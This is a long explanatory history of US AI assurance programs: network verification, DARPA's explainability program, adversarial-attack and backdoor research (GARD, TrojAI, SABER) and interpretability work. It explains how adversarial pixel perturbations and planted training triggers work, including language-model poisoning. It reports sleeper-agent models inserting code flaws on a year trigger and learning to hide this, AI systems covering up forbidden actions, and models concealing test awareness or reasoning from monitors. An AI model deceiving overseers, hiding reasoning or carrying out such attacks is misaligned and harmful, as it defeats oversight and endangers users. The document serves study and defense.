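A proof needs a specification, and nobody knows how to write one for many of the tasks given to neural networks. An engineer can state exactly how a kernel should respond to a memory request. But engineers use neural networks for tasks like detecting pedestrians because no one can write a rule, in terms of pixel values, that separates all images with a pedestrian from all images without one.

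Researchers therefore often prove a narrower property called local robustness. For a given image x and a small number ε, they try to show that

f(x′) = f(x) for every x′ in which no pixel differs from x by more than ε

where f is the network's classification. A proof of this rules out a large number of small disturbances at once. But it applies only around the images the researchers chose, and if the network was wrong about the original image, the proof shows that it is reliably wrong. The property also doesn't cover ordinary changes such as a shadow or a different camera angle, which can alter many pixels by a large amount.

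It is easier to specify what the whole vehicle should do, such as stay within a certain distance of the centerline. Fremont and colleagues tested behavior at this level. But the result then depends on how closely the simulator's images match those from a real camera. As in HACMS, an error in the model of the world can make the result misleading.

The computation needed for verification also grows quickly with network size. In a common type of network, each artificial neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and passes its input along unchanged. Once it is clear which neurons are on, the network is a linear formula that is easy to analyze. But if n neurons could be on or off depending on the input, an exact check may have to consider up to 2ⁿ combinations. Twenty such neurons give about a million combinations, and 300 give about 2 × 10⁹⁰, far too many to check one by one.

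Good tools avoid most of these combinations, as they do in ordinary software verification, but no known method avoids the problem in every case. Many tools save time by calculating only an upper and lower limit for each neuron, but these limits can be much too wide. Suppose two neurons always produce the same number, between 0 and 1, and the network subtracts one from the other. The true answer is always 0, but a tool that uses only the two ranges calculates a range of −1 to 1. Such errors tend to grow from layer to layer, so the tool may be unable to prove that a safe network is safe.

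Vanderbilt's targets show the program's intended scale. The team wanted to verify networks the size of VGG-16, a 2014 image classifier with about 138 million parameters (adjustable numbers), in under 60 minutes at design time. That was ambitious, but companies were soon training much larger networks.

Ellis, Wigness and Fiondella (2023), in *A Mapping of Assurance Techniques for Learning Enabled Autonomous Systems*, credit Assured Autonomy with advancing formal methods and run-time monitoring. But they note that formal methods remain hard to scale and that no framework exists for judging how thorough or effective the many available techniques are. A buyer might therefore have several kinds of assurance evidence for a vehicle and still not know whether the evidence was enough.

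### The gap between the races and assurance

The table shows how many years passed between each race and the start of each assurance program, counting HACMS from its kickoff and Assured Autonomy from its announcement.

| | To HACMS (August 2012) | To Assured Autonomy (August 2017) |
|---|---|---|
| First race (March 2004) | 8.4 | 13.4 |
| Second race (October 2005) | 6.8 | 11.9 |
| Urban Challenge (November 2007) | 4.8 | 9.8 |

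The fairest single figure for the gap is probably the 11.9 years between the second race, in 2005, and Assured Autonomy. That race was the first that any vehicle finished, and some of the vehicles' software already learned from data. When DARPA announced Assured Autonomy, it described driverless vehicles as descendants of research from the 2005 race.

Some of this delay was unavoidable. The seL4 proof did not exist in 2005. Neural networks only became the standard way to interpret camera images after 2012, so a program to verify them in 2005 would have had few important systems to work on. But DARPA could have paid for monitors that recognize unfamiliar conditions, or scored vehicles on whether they stopped when their sensors became unreliable, without any new mathematics. By the time it funded this work on a large scale, companies had spent years developing driverless cars, and their main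 designs were already in place.

### Use in practice and in large models

Run-time assurance has come closest to official acceptance. *Safety, Trust, and Ethics Considerations for Human-AI Teaming in Aerospace Control* reports that the industry recommendations ASTM F3269-21 and an earlier version were the first to explain how to use it to certify an aircraft. The paper describes run-time assurance as the most likely near-term route for advanced control systems until engineers can prove more about neural networks. The basic idea did not originate with DARPA's Assured Autonomy program, because the earlier version of the recommendations came out in 2017, the year DARPA announced the program.

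Proofs about the networks themselves have had much less effect on certification. Galois, a company that worked on both HACMS and Assured Autonomy, says in *Assured Learning* that civil aviation rules make it "extremely difficult, if not impossible" to use current neural networks in flight control. DARPA promised that Assured Autonomy would produce a set of public tools, and the program has a website for them. In May 2022, nearly five years after the announcement, the Department of Defense's *Assured Autonomy* (2022) still described the tools' use in commercial and military products as something expected.

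The methods for proving what a network will do don't extend to today's large language models. These models can have hundreds of billions of parameters or more, over a thousand times as many as VGG-16. Faster computers and better proof tools may help with size, but they won't provide the specification of correct behavior that a proof requires. An engineer can specify that a taxiing aircraft should stay near the centerline, but there is no comparable formula for a helpful and honest answer to any question a person might ask.

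Monitoring and separation carry over better because neither requires a proof about the model. Developers can watch a model's outputs and have simpler software block certain actions, although the monitor still needs a way to recognize a bad action. They can also run the model on a verified kernel like seL4, which would stop it from reading or changing data it has no permission to use. The kernel doesn't check the content the model sends through approved channels, so a model allowed to write software or advise people could still deliver bad code or bad advice.

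## DARPA's Explainable AI program, 2017 to 2021

In May 2017, DARPA started Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI), a four-year program to help people who use AI systems decide when to rely on them. Assured Autonomy, announced three months later, was meant for the engineers who build vehicles. XAI's first manager, David Gunning, had earlier run the program that paid for CALO.

### Why DARPA started the program

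An expert system like MYCIN could list the rules behind a diagnosis, but a neural network has only a very large number of parameters adjusted during training. This became a practical problem as neural networks spread after 2012. DARPA formulated the program in 2015, spent a year consulting researchers, and issued the solicitation in August 2016.

At a briefing for bidders that month, *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (Gunning, 2016) listed questions that a user might want to ask a system, including "Why did you do that?", "When do you fail?" and "How do I correct an error?" DARPA wanted each team to build a model that was easier to explain and an interface that presented the explanations, so each team needed experts in both machine learning and human-computer interaction. Researchers in a separate technical area would summarize what psychologists knew about explanation and turn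 it into a computational model that could predict which explanations would work.

Gunning expected to fund 8 to 12 development teams at $800,000 to $2 million a year each. DARPA chose 11, which would cost $35 million to $88 million over four years at those rates. It gave the psychology work to a team led by the Florida Institute for Human and Machine Cognition, and the Naval Research Laboratory ran the evaluation.

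The teams worked on two kinds of problem. In data analysis, a system might search large amounts of video for trucks being loaded and explain why it chose each clip, and an analyst would decide which clips were false alarms. In autonomy, a simulated drone would learn to fly missions by trial and error and explain its decisions afterward, and an operator would decide which missions to give it next.

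DARPA planned to measure whether users were satisfied with the explanations, could predict what the system would do, did their own task better, and trusted the system when they should. Teams could earn "extra credit" if users found and corrected the system's errors. None of these measures directly tested whether an explanation matched what had happened inside the model. A user who predicts a system's behavior well has probably received accurate explanations, but users can also be satisfied with wrong ones.

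DARPA also planned to have the teams work on common problems in the second phase, as its speech researchers had done since the 1980s. It dropped this plan because the managers decided they would learn more from a variety of problems. The Naval Research Laboratory instead developed a system for scoring the design of each team's user studies, including the choice of task, users and hypothesis. The scoring probably improved the experiments, but nobody could rank the teams' explanations the way DARPA had ranked speech recognizers by word error rate.

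### The assumed trade-off between accuracy and explainability

DARPA built the program around the idea that the most accurate methods are the hardest to explain. A chart in Gunning's briefing put deep learning (neural networks with many layers) at the top for accuracy and near the bottom for explainability. Decision trees, which reach an answer through a series of simple questions, were at the opposite end. The chart was labeled "notional", so the positions weren't measurements. Gunning and Aha's 2019 paper, *DARPA's Explainable Artificial Intelligence Program*, still described a seemingly "inherent tension" between accuracy and explainability.

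By the end of the program, its managers thought explainability and performance conflicted less than they had assumed. They had seen cases where explainability improved performance, and suggested that training a system to give explanations also gives it extra information about the task. They added that this might not hold in every case.

Matt Turek, who took over from Gunning in 2019, described one example, Guided Zoom, in his July 2021 presentation *Explainable AI (XAI)*. The team led by the University of California, Berkeley developed the technique. After a network classifies an image, Guided Zoom finds the part of the image that the network relied on and compares it with the evidence for that class in the training data. If the two don't match well, another class may be the better answer. The table gives the accuracy on three sets of images whose classes are easy to confuse, and the share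 of the original errors that the technique eliminated.

| Images | Ordinary network | With Guided Zoom | Reduction in errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Birds | 82.3% | 85.0% | 15% |
| Dogs | 86.9% | 88.3% | 11% |
| Aircraft | 87.5% | 88.9% | 11% |

These gains are useful, but they don't refute the original assumption of a trade-off, because the network inside Guided Zoom is as hard to understand as before. To refute it, researchers would need a model that people can follow from start to finish and that classifies the same images equally well.

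### How the teams explained their models

DARPA grouped the methods into three strategies, and Gunning and Aha describe how each team applied them.

"Deep explanation" meant changing or adding to a neural network so that it produced explanations. Raytheon BBN's team matched individual neurons in an image network to concepts such as wheels and handlebars. If those neurons were active when the network classified a picture, the system could generate the sentence "this object is a bicycle because it has two wheels and handlebars".

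Teams working on "interpretable models" tried to replace the opaque network or build more structure into it. The University of Texas at Dallas worked on a family of probabilistic models that includes decision trees and let users correct the model and add background knowledge.

In "model induction," researchers treated the finished model as a black box and experimented on it. The best-known method, LIME, came out in 2016, before the program began. It makes many slightly altered copies of one input, records the model's output for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to the results. The weights show which features mattered most near that input. Researchers at Charles River Analytics went further with a pedestrian detector. They systematically added and removed concepts that a person would recognize, measured the effect on the output, and built a causal model from the results.

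Rutgers University developed software that explained a model's conclusion by searching the training data for the few examples most likely to lead a person to the same conclusion, much as a teacher picks examples for a class.

### How a saliency map works

Several teams used saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an image that most affect a network's output. The simplest kind uses calculus. Let S be the network's score for a class such as "truck", and let xᵢ be the brightness of pixel i. The saliency of that pixel is

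Mᵢ = |∂S/∂xᵢ|

A gradient saliency map shows how fast an image classifier's score changes when a given pixel gets slightly brighter or darker, whether the score rises or falls. Software for training neural networks already calculates how the output depends on each parameter, so it can easily do the same for each pixel. Researchers then display the values as a heat map over the image.

Consider a tiny network with three pixels, each with a brightness from 0 to 1, and the score

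S = 2 × max(0, x₁ − x₂) + 0.5 × x₃

The "max" part is a neuron that is on when the first pixel is brighter than the second. If the pixels are 0.9, 0.4 and 0.8, the neuron is on and the score is 1.4. The three rates of change are 2, −2 and 0.5, and the map shows their absolute values, 2, 2 and 0.5. A user can correctly conclude that small changes to the first two pixels would affect the score much more than small changes to the third.

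But the map doesn't show that the first two pixels push the score in opposite directions, or that the network is comparing them. With real images, a map that highlights a truck's wheels doesn't show whether the network responded to their shape, their color or the mud around them.

The map also shows only the effect of small changes. If the pixels are 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8, the neuron is off and the map shows 0, 0 and 0.5, so the first pixel now looks irrelevant. But raising it to 0.9 would lift the score from 0.4 to 1.0, while raising the third pixel to its maximum would lift the score only to 0.5.

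Other kinds of saliency map avoid some of these problems. One approach covers up parts of the image and measures how far the score falls, which captures larger changes but requires running the network many times. Raytheon BBN's team used Grad-CAM, which works on a late layer of the network, where each channel responds to a larger pattern. It averages the rate of change over each channel Aₖ to get a weight aₖ, and then calculates

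map = max(0, Σ aₖAₖ)

This keeps only the areas that count in favor of the class. The result is less noisy but blurrier, and it still shows which areas supported the classification but not what in those areas mattered.

### Results of the user studies

According to Turek, about 12,700 people took part in the program's user studies. Researchers guided about 1,900 of them through an experiment in person or by video, and the other 10,800 worked on their own, for example through Amazon's online marketplace for small tasks.

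A group at Oregon State University ran some of the most informative studies. In *From "no clear winner" to an effective Explainable Artificial Intelligence process*, Dodge, Anderson and colleagues first tested 124 people on a simple strategy game in which an AI agent controlled a tank and chose which of four areas to attack. Of the four groups of participants, one got saliency maps, one got bar charts of the different kinds of reward the agent expected, one got both, and one got no explanation.

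Participants predicted each of 14 decisions before seeing it, then wrote down how they thought the agent worked. Only the group with both kinds of explanation wrote significantly better descriptions than the group with none. The bar charts helped people predict the agent's next move more than the saliency maps did, but predictions in all four groups varied widely from one decision to another. The researchers found no evidence that any group improved with practice.

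The researchers wondered whether people struggled because the agent had no coherent model of the game. They built a new agent that planned by predicting the consequences of its moves, and let users look through those predictions. In a study with 22 students, the 11 who could see the predictions made 48 comments that used the explanations to discuss the agent's reasoning, compared with 20 from the 11 who saw explanations without predictions. This is encouraging, but the sample was small, and more comments don't necessarily mean better decisions.

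The clearest improvement came from changing what users did with the explanations. The US Army has used the after-action review since the 1970s to have soldiers compare what should have happened with what did happen and discuss why. The Oregon State group adapted it for AI by having users say what they expected the agent to do, watch what it did, and then write down the reasons. The researchers gave two groups the same explanations, had one group follow the procedure, and asked both to find flaws in the agent's reasoning. Those who followed the procedure reported an average of 13.2 problems, against 6.3 for the others. They also found significantly more of the 10 known flaws, and a larger share of their reports were correct. The study is evidence for the procedure, but it doesn't show how much the explanations helped, because both groups had them.

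Radiologists tested the Rutgers method on chest images in a study with GE Healthcare. The software judged whether a patient had a collapsed lung and showed similar cases to explain its answer. According to Turek, the radiologists were better at predicting the software's answer than at predicting the patient's condition. Being able to predict the answer is useful for understanding how the software behaves, but it won't help a doctor treat the patient if the doctor can't recognize when the answer is wrong.

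Turek also draws some general lessons from the studies:

- Users preferred systems that explained their decisions.
- Explanations improved performance only when the task was hard enough for people to need them.
- They helped more when the AI was wrong, and were particularly valuable in unusual cases.
- The mental effort of interpreting an explanation could make performance worse.

The Berkeley team also increased trust by letting users give a driving system advice in the form of written rules. Users trusted this system significantly more than one that only explained itself. Turek reports that the advice made the driving safer too, which matters because greater trust in a system that drives no better would be harmful.

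Later research suggests that explanations add less than DARPA hoped. A meta-analysis covering 4,589 participants found that, on average, people with explained AI advice did better at their tasks than people with no AI help. But when it compared explained with unexplained advice, using data on 7,706 participants, the gain was small, so most of the benefit seems to come from the advice itself. Studies with a higher risk of bias tended to report larger gains.

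### What the managers thought had worked

Gunning, Turek and two colleagues assessed the program as it ended in 2021. They were proudest of the user studies. Explanations had proved hard to measure, and the teams that measured them best combined computer scientists with psychologists or specialists in human-computer interaction. The program's managers still considered user studies the only really dependable test of an explanation.

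The Florida team reviewed the psychological research and described how explanation works, which helped the evaluators design their tests. But the computational model that DARPA had asked for proved too ambitious. Without it, researchers could not predict whether an explanation would help and had to run a new experiment each time.

The managers also concluded that no single method of explanation suits everyone. A doctor, for example, explains a diagnosis differently to a patient than to a review board. Software that could adapt its explanations to the person was still a long way off. Researchers at Charles River Analytics found that many agents that seemed to perform well were extremely brittle and hard to explain. They also found that people formed "fantastically wrong" ideas about how an AI worked and were slow to give them up.

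### Influence on research

The managers believed the program had spurred research both inside and outside it. DARPA probably helped make "XAI" the usual name for the field. The number of XAI papers grew quickly after 2016, but so did machine learning as a whole, so the growth is weak evidence of DARPA's influence.

DARPA appears to have joined a field that was already growing, since researchers had published gradient-based saliency maps by 2014 and LIME by 2016. Gunning and Aha acknowledge that DARPA chose its three strategies from promising research of the time, including existing techniques for matching neurons to concepts. Researchers had also actively studied explanation for expert systems in the 1970s and 1980s, and had learned then that a summary of a system's inner workings often fails to satisfy users.

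The case that the work would not have happened without DARPA is stronger for the experiments on people. Machine learning researchers could publish a new kind of heat map without testing it on users, and many did. DARPA required its teams to run user studies and paid an outside laboratory to check the studies' design. It seems unlikely that anyone else would have funded experiments on this scale at the time.

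The program also produced the XAI Toolkit, a public website that collects the teams' software, papers and lessons. One tool from Carnegie Mellon helped people spot deliberately corrupted image classifiers, and DARPA tested it with another agency's program on that problem.

### Criticisms and replies

Many critics argue that an explanation can be convincing but false. *Why Is the Current XAI Not Meeting the Expectations?*, published in Communications of the ACM, warns that an explanation may name a cause the system did not use, and that users might pick whichever explanation best fits what they already believe.

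In 2018, Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested whether saliency maps depend on what a network has learned. They replaced a trained network's parameters with random numbers, which erased that learning. A map that reflected the network's reasoning should have changed completely, but some popular methods produced nearly the same map as before because they were mostly picking out edges in the image. Simple gradient maps and Grad-CAM did change, so the result counts against particular methods, not saliency maps in general. Passing the test shows that a map depends on the network, but not that a user will draw the right conclusion from it.

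Explanations can also make people trust a system too much. AIhub's *Are model explanations useful in practice?* (2023) describes an experiment in which people had to match scientific papers with suitable reviewers. Some saw highlights from popular explanation methods. Most of these participants thought the highlights helped, and they became more confident, but their decisions were significantly worse.

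DARPA had anticipated this danger, so its stated goal was "appropriate" trust. Researchers at Rutgers found that their examples helped people judge when to trust a model's predictions about familiar kinds of images. The after-action procedure also partly addresses the danger, because people who have to commit to a prediction first are less likely to accept whatever the system does. But these results come from controlled experiments, and a busy analyst may skip the extra steps.

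In 2019 Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued that for high-stakes decisions people should stop explaining black boxes and use models simple enough to understand directly. She pointed out that an explanation of a complex model cannot be completely faithful, because it would then be identical to the model, and nobody would need the original. If a simple explanation agrees with the model 90 percent of the time, the user doesn't know which 10 percent of cases it gets wrong.

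Rudin also denied that simple models are generally less accurate, and criticized DARPA's chart for presenting a trade-off without data. In her best example, she and her colleagues found that a few short rules based on age, sex and past offenses predicted rearrest about as well as COMPAS, a proprietary scoring tool that American courts use.

Rudin's argument is very strong for decisions based on a table of facts about a person, but weaker for the problems DARPA chose. Nobody has a short list of rules that can find trucks in video, for the same reason that nobody can write a specification for detecting pedestrians. Rudin's group has built image classifiers that compare parts of a picture with stored examples, but these still use a neural network to make the comparison. DARPA also funded some of the work she wanted under "interpretable models". The chart was misleading as a general claim about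 machine learning, but the trade-off it showed was real for much of the program's work.

### Interpretability research on large models

While DARPA's teams were testing explanations on users, another group of researchers began studying what neural networks compute internally, work they called mechanistic interpretability. *Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) traces the term to Chris Olah, who first used it publicly in 2020 in a series of articles by researchers at OpenAI. Olah wanted to distinguish the work from saliency maps, which dominated research on image models but were increasingly doubted.

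The "induction head", for example, helps a language model continue a repeated pattern. Given the text "ABABA", one part of the model finds the earlier places where "A" appeared and another identifies what came next, so the model predicts "B". Researchers can test this explanation by changing or disabling those parts and checking whether the prediction changes as expected. A saliency map might show that the earlier letters mattered, but it would not show how the model used them.

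*Towards Uncovering How Large Language Model Works* (2024) also contrasts methods such as LIME with mechanistic interpretability. Methods like LIME explain one prediction at a time and need only a model's inputs and outputs, so they work on almost any model. Mechanistic interpretability aims at a general understanding of a particular model and requires access to its parameters and internal activity. This gives the companies that own the largest models a considerable advantage over university researchers in studying them.

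The people behind the two efforts also had different motives. In their 2021 assessment, DARPA's managers wrote that the "AI apocalypse" had faded into "a distant curiosity". Saphra and Wiegreffe report that many newcomers to mechanistic interpretability joined because they thought language models might threaten humanity's existence. Charities that shared this concern gave millions of dollars in grants. Much of the leading work came from OpenAI and then Anthropic, where several of the original researchers had moved. University researchers had been doing similar work on language models since about 2016, and some complained that the newcomers kept rediscovering their results. The federal government made interpretability a priority only in 2025 and 2026.

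This research owes little directly to DARPA's program. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) traces the field's history from work on simple networks in the 1960s through image models and language models without mentioning the program. Olah was reacting to saliency maps, but those were common before DARPA paid for any.

The program's closest link to later interpretability research is its work on individual neurons. Raytheon BBN's explanations assumed that a neuron could stand for a concept such as "wheel". Interpretability researchers later emphasized that many neurons respond to several unrelated things, so a label like this can be badly misleading. Many of them turned to sparse autoencoders, separate networks that learn to break a model's activity into a larger number of simpler features. By mid-2024 they could do this for models with billions of parameters.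 Recently some researchers have gone back to neurons. *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), a study from the company Goodfire, found that neurons in language models can be described concisely and that their activity is predictable. Its method examines the small circuits around each neuron, which is much more sophisticated than attaching a single label.

Understanding a whole model has proved very difficult. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) reports that Google DeepMind's team moved away from that goal during 2025 and now concentrates on specific safety problems where it can measure progress. Anthropic announced a similar change on December 3, 2026. Its team now favors research likely to help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months, according to *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026).

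Part of the reason is that developers are becoming less able to monitor models by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2, for example, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. AI systems have also broken into real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, and investigators want to know what a model was "thinking" when it did so. These questions resemble those Gunning listed in 2016, but now mostly developers and investigators ask them, rather than analysts and drone operators.

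One promising tool produces explanations in plain English. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a language model to turn activations, the numbers a model computes internally, into a written description. They trained a second copy to reconstruct the activations from the description. Training rewards the pair for making the reconstruction as close as possible to the original, so the description has to contain information about the model's internal state. During an audit before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, the method revealed cases where the model's activations reflected a belief that it was being tested, but its output didn't mention this.

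This requirement is stricter than user satisfaction, but it doesn't fully prevent false explanations. Nothing in the training directly rewards a description for being true or easy to understand, and two networks could in principle pass information in wording that misleads a human reader. The researchers therefore checked their main findings with independent methods. Lindsey writes that it is becoming more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that directly inspect a model's internal activity.

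## Programs on adversarial attacks and hidden triggers in AI models

Most of the errors that DARPA's explainability teams studied were accidental, but in 2019 two American agencies announced programs on deliberate ones. DARPA's Guaranteeing AI Robustness Against Deception (GARD) dealt with attackers who alter a model's inputs. The Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), roughly the intelligence agencies' counterpart to DARPA, started Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) to find models that had been sabotaged during training. *Advancing the Research and Development of Assured Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2020), from a joint working group of the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies, names the two agencies' programs as the leaders in this kind of research across defense and intelligence.

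### How the two attacks work

Researchers outside government knew about both weaknesses before either program began. In 2013 a team from Google and several universities reported that they could make an image classifier give a wrong answer by changing pixels too slightly for a person to notice. Google employed several of these researchers, so it paid for part of this early work.

A simple case shows why such small changes matter. Suppose a model's score for a class is a weighted sum of the pixel values, S = Σwᵢxᵢ. If an attacker moves every value by ε in whichever direction raises the score, the score rises by

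ε × Σ|wᵢ|

A color image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values. If a model's score is a weighted sum of these values and the weights have an average size of 0.01, moving each value by 0.01 on a scale from 0 to 1 can raise the score by about 15. For small changes, a neural network behaves enough like such a sum for this method to work. The attacker calculates how the score responds to each pixel, as saliency-map software does, and shifts every pixel in the harmful direction.

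Planting a trigger requires access to the training data or to the model itself. An attacker might add a small yellow square to some training images of stop signs and relabel them as speed limit signs. The model learns to classify ordinary signs correctly, but to classify stop signs with the square as speed limit signs. It passes ordinary tests because the test images don't contain the square. Researchers at New York University described an attack of this kind in 2017. Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, credit them with the first such attack on image classifiers.

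Language models have the same weakness. Reese's team describes an experiment in which researchers poisoned 0.1 percent of a model's pretraining data. Three of the four kinds of attack they tried still had a measurable effect after safety training.

### GARD and attackers who adapt

According to *Algorithmic Robustness* (2023), GARD aimed in part to find the properties that make a system more robust and to encourage effective defenses. Some of its researchers worked on theory, while others built defenses or ways to test them. DARPA wanted defenses that would work against many kinds of attack, because researchers had mostly been dealing with one attack at a time.

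*Adversarial Machine Learning and Cybersecurity* (2023) lists a virtual testbed, a toolbox and a benchmarking dataset among GARD's results. The testbed, Armory, runs attacks against a defended model and measures how much its performance drops. The toolbox contains ready-made attacks and defenses. IBM released it in 2018, and DARPA later helped extend it. The dataset consists of photographs of real places containing printed patches meant to fool object detectors.

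Shared tests are harder to design for security than for speech recognition. A recording of a traveler asking about flights stays the same when somebody builds a better recognizer, but an attacker who knows about a defense can design an attack around it. A defense that does well against every attack in a toolbox can therefore still fail against an attacker who has studied that defense.

Researchers repeatedly broke published defenses. In 2020 Florian Tramèr and three colleagues got past all 13 they examined, although the designers had tried to allow for attackers who knew how the defenses worked. An attack in *A LLM Assisted Exploitation of AI-Guardian* (2023) cut the accuracy of another published defense to zero. These results are evidence about the field in general, but they don't show how well GARD's own defenses would have held up. They suggest that good testing tools were likely to stay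 useful longer than any particular defense.

### How NIST scored trigger detectors

IARPA assumed that an agency would get its models from an outside developer and never see the training data. Each team in TrojAI therefore had to write software that examined a finished model and estimated the probability that it contained a trigger.

The evaluators, led by NIST, trained 19,264 models for the program, about half of them with triggers. The smallest had only a few layers, and the largest had 9 billion parameters. In each round, NIST released some models for the teams to study and kept others secret. Teams sent in their software, and NIST ran it on its own computers without a network connection. NIST was using the common task method from DARPA's speech program, but with stricter secrecy. It had a reliable answer key because the evaluators had planted the triggers themselves.

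At first NIST scored detectors by cross-entropy. If a model has a trigger and the detector assigns probability p to there being one, the penalty is −ln p, which is 0.69 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01. A single confident mistake could therefore spoil a good average, so teams spent a lot of time adjusting their probabilities to avoid extreme values.

The program later switched its main measure to ROC-AUC, the chance that a detector rates a randomly chosen model with a trigger as more likely to have one than a randomly chosen clean model. A perfect detector scores 1, and random guessing scores 0.5.

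A high score doesn't guarantee that a detector is useful in practice, because sabotaged models are presumably much rarer outside the tests. Suppose a detector catches 90 percent of models with triggers and wrongly flags 10 percent of clean ones. In NIST's tests, about 90 percent of the models it flagged would have triggers. If only 10 of 10,000 models on a public website had triggers, the detector would catch 9 of them and also flag 999 clean models.

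### Detection results from 2020 to 2024

The teams settled on two main methods. In trigger inversion, software searches for a small change that makes a model give the same wrong answer for many different inputs. If a small patch makes the model label almost every picture of a dog as a cat, somebody may have planted it. For one object detection round, existing tools needed an average of 50 hours per model for this search, but NIST allowed 10 minutes. Purdue University's team cut the search time to a few hundred seconds by narrowing the search as it ran.

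Weight analysis looks for unusual statistical patterns in a model's parameters. It is much faster but tends to work less well on large models, where an attacker can spread a trigger over many small changes.

The table gives the best ROC-AUC that Reese's team lists for trigger inversion in each round. The last row covers all the detectors that teams submitted.

| Task | Rounds | Best score in each round |
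|---|---|---|
| Image classification | June, August and December 2020; February 2021; September 2022 | 0.91, 0.91, 0.92, 0.93, 0.86 |
| Language tasks with smaller models | March, April, May and September 2021; January 2022 | 0.95, 0.94, 0.92, 0.92, 0.92 |
| Object detection | August 2022; February 2023 | 0.96, 0.93 |
| Agents in a simple game world | July and August 2023 | 1.00, 1.00 |
| Android malware detection | November 2023 | 0.99 |
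| Botnet traffic detection | February 2024 | 0.71 |
| Large language models | April 2024 | 1.00 |
| Large language models | October 2024 | Below 0.60 |

These are good results for models the teams had never seen, but detectors often depended on the details of their round. When NIST ran detectors from each of three image rounds on models from the other two, many did much worse than in their own round. A group that included Purdue improved at this over time. NIST also kept a second secret set of models to check whether teams were using repeated submissions to tune their software to the first. It found no sign of this in the round it examined most closely.

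False alarms were a persistent problem. A model can learn a misleading shortcut on its own, for example by associating cows with grass, and an attacker could exploit it much like a planted trigger. A detector that flags such a model has found a real fault, but under NIST's answer key the detection is a false alarm.

### What changed with language models

Purdue's winning method in April 2024 searched for the planted response instead of the trigger. The evaluators had trained each sabotaged model to produce a fixed piece of text when its input contained the trigger. Such a model learns the text so well that it tends to complete it if the first word appears after an ordinary question. The software tried each entry in the model's vocabulary as the first word and looked for continuations to which the model assigned unusually high probability.

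The perfect score came from only 12 test models. A detector that misjudged one model in ten would still have had a 28 percent chance of getting all 12 right. The round also included only triggers that worked more than 95 percent of the time. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute later ran the four detectors with perfect scores on models with less dependable triggers. The results varied widely, and the worst detector did about as well as guessing. Less dependable triggers can still be useful to an attacker who can try them many times.

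In October 2024, none of the detectors reached 0.6 on 136 test models. Reese and colleagues conclude that the traditional methods are "obsolete and computationally infeasible" for today's largest models because there are so many possible text inputs and because newer triggers, such as abstract concepts, are so subtle.

### Removing triggers

Late in the program IARPA also asked teams to repair models, since throwing away an expensive model is often impractical. NIST scored repairs by

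fidelity = (A₀ − A₁)/A₀ × C₁/C₀

Here A is how often the trigger works, C is the model's accuracy on ordinary inputs, and 0 and 1 mean before and after the repair. A repair that cuts the trigger's success from 100 percent to 20 percent and accuracy from 90 percent to 81 percent scores 0.8 × 0.9, or 0.72.

The best method for image classifiers scored above 0.9. For language models, the best score on a leaderboard from late 2024 was 0.52, compared with 0.45 for an entry named after NIST's sample software. Triggers still worked about two-thirds of the time on average after the best team's repairs, and Reese's team says complete removal is still an unsolved problem.

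The most durable result of IARPA's TrojAI program is probably its public collection of sabotaged models, although fewer outside researchers took part than the agency had hoped. Research on triggers was new when TrojAI began, so the program had more room to shape its field than DARPA's explainability program did. A company would also probably have had little reason to train thousands of sabotaged models for other people to study.

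### SABER and AI Quantified

DARPA's next program in this area, Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER), studies attacks outside the laboratory. Bastian (2025) presented it to bidders on March 12, 2025. DARPA pointed out that researchers had mostly demonstrated attacks in conditions where they controlled the data and could see inside the model, so nobody knew how well the attacks would work in a real military operation.

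In its solicitation, *HR001125S0009 SABER*, DARPA asks for tools that a red team can use to test AI in ground and air systems. DARPA (2025) told bidders in written answers that the program covers attacks on the computer running a model as well as attacks on the model itself. It also said that the program focuses on models that classify or detect things and excludes language models. SABER therefore leaves out the models on which TrojAI's detectors did worst. AFCEA's *DOD Agency Propelling the Evolution of AI Red Teaming* describes teams developing tools and techniques for the red team.

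AI Quantified (AIQ) deals with reliability when there is no attacker. DARPA (2024) said in its May announcement that slightly rewording a question could completely change a chatbot's answer, so a good test score doesn't guarantee good performance elsewhere. According to DARPA's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)*, the program is testing whether mathematics and better measurement can guarantee when a capability "will or will not manifest".

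Bidders had until August 13, 2024, to submit proposals. NJIT's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* lists two technical areas, mathematical foundations and evaluation. SRI International received an award in May 2025, according to SAM Daily's *Artificial Intelligence Quantified (AIQ)* (2025). Kitware's *Guaranteeing Foundation Models for High-Stakes Settings* (2025) announced a $3.7 million contract to test AI systems and build an evaluation toolkit called MAGNET. A planted trigger would be a hard case for any guarantee from this work, because one added word can change what a model does.

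### Why agencies funded security problems first

Agencies took up attacks on AI earlier and more readily than they took up models with misaligned goals, possibly because attacks are easier to explain and measure. An official can tell Congress who might sabotage a model, and can measure a defense by how often the attack fails. Misaligned goals involve no attacker to name, and researchers have no ground truth about which models have them. Robustness is now also one of three federal priorities behind AI Forge, the American program begun in 2026.

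A program is easier to justify and manage when it has an adversary and a common score. GARD, TrojAI and SABER fit this explanation, as does HACMS, which hired hackers. But DARPA has also funded safety work that lacked one or both. AI Quantified has no adversary, Assured Autonomy was mainly about accidents, and the explainability program had neither an adversary nor a common score.

Researchers can also plant misaligned goals in models, as NIST did with triggers, to score methods for detecting or removing them. In 2024 a team led by Anthropic trained language models to behave helpfully when the prompt gave the year as 2023 but to insert security flaws into code when the year was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove the behavior, and adversarial training sometimes taught the models to hide it better.

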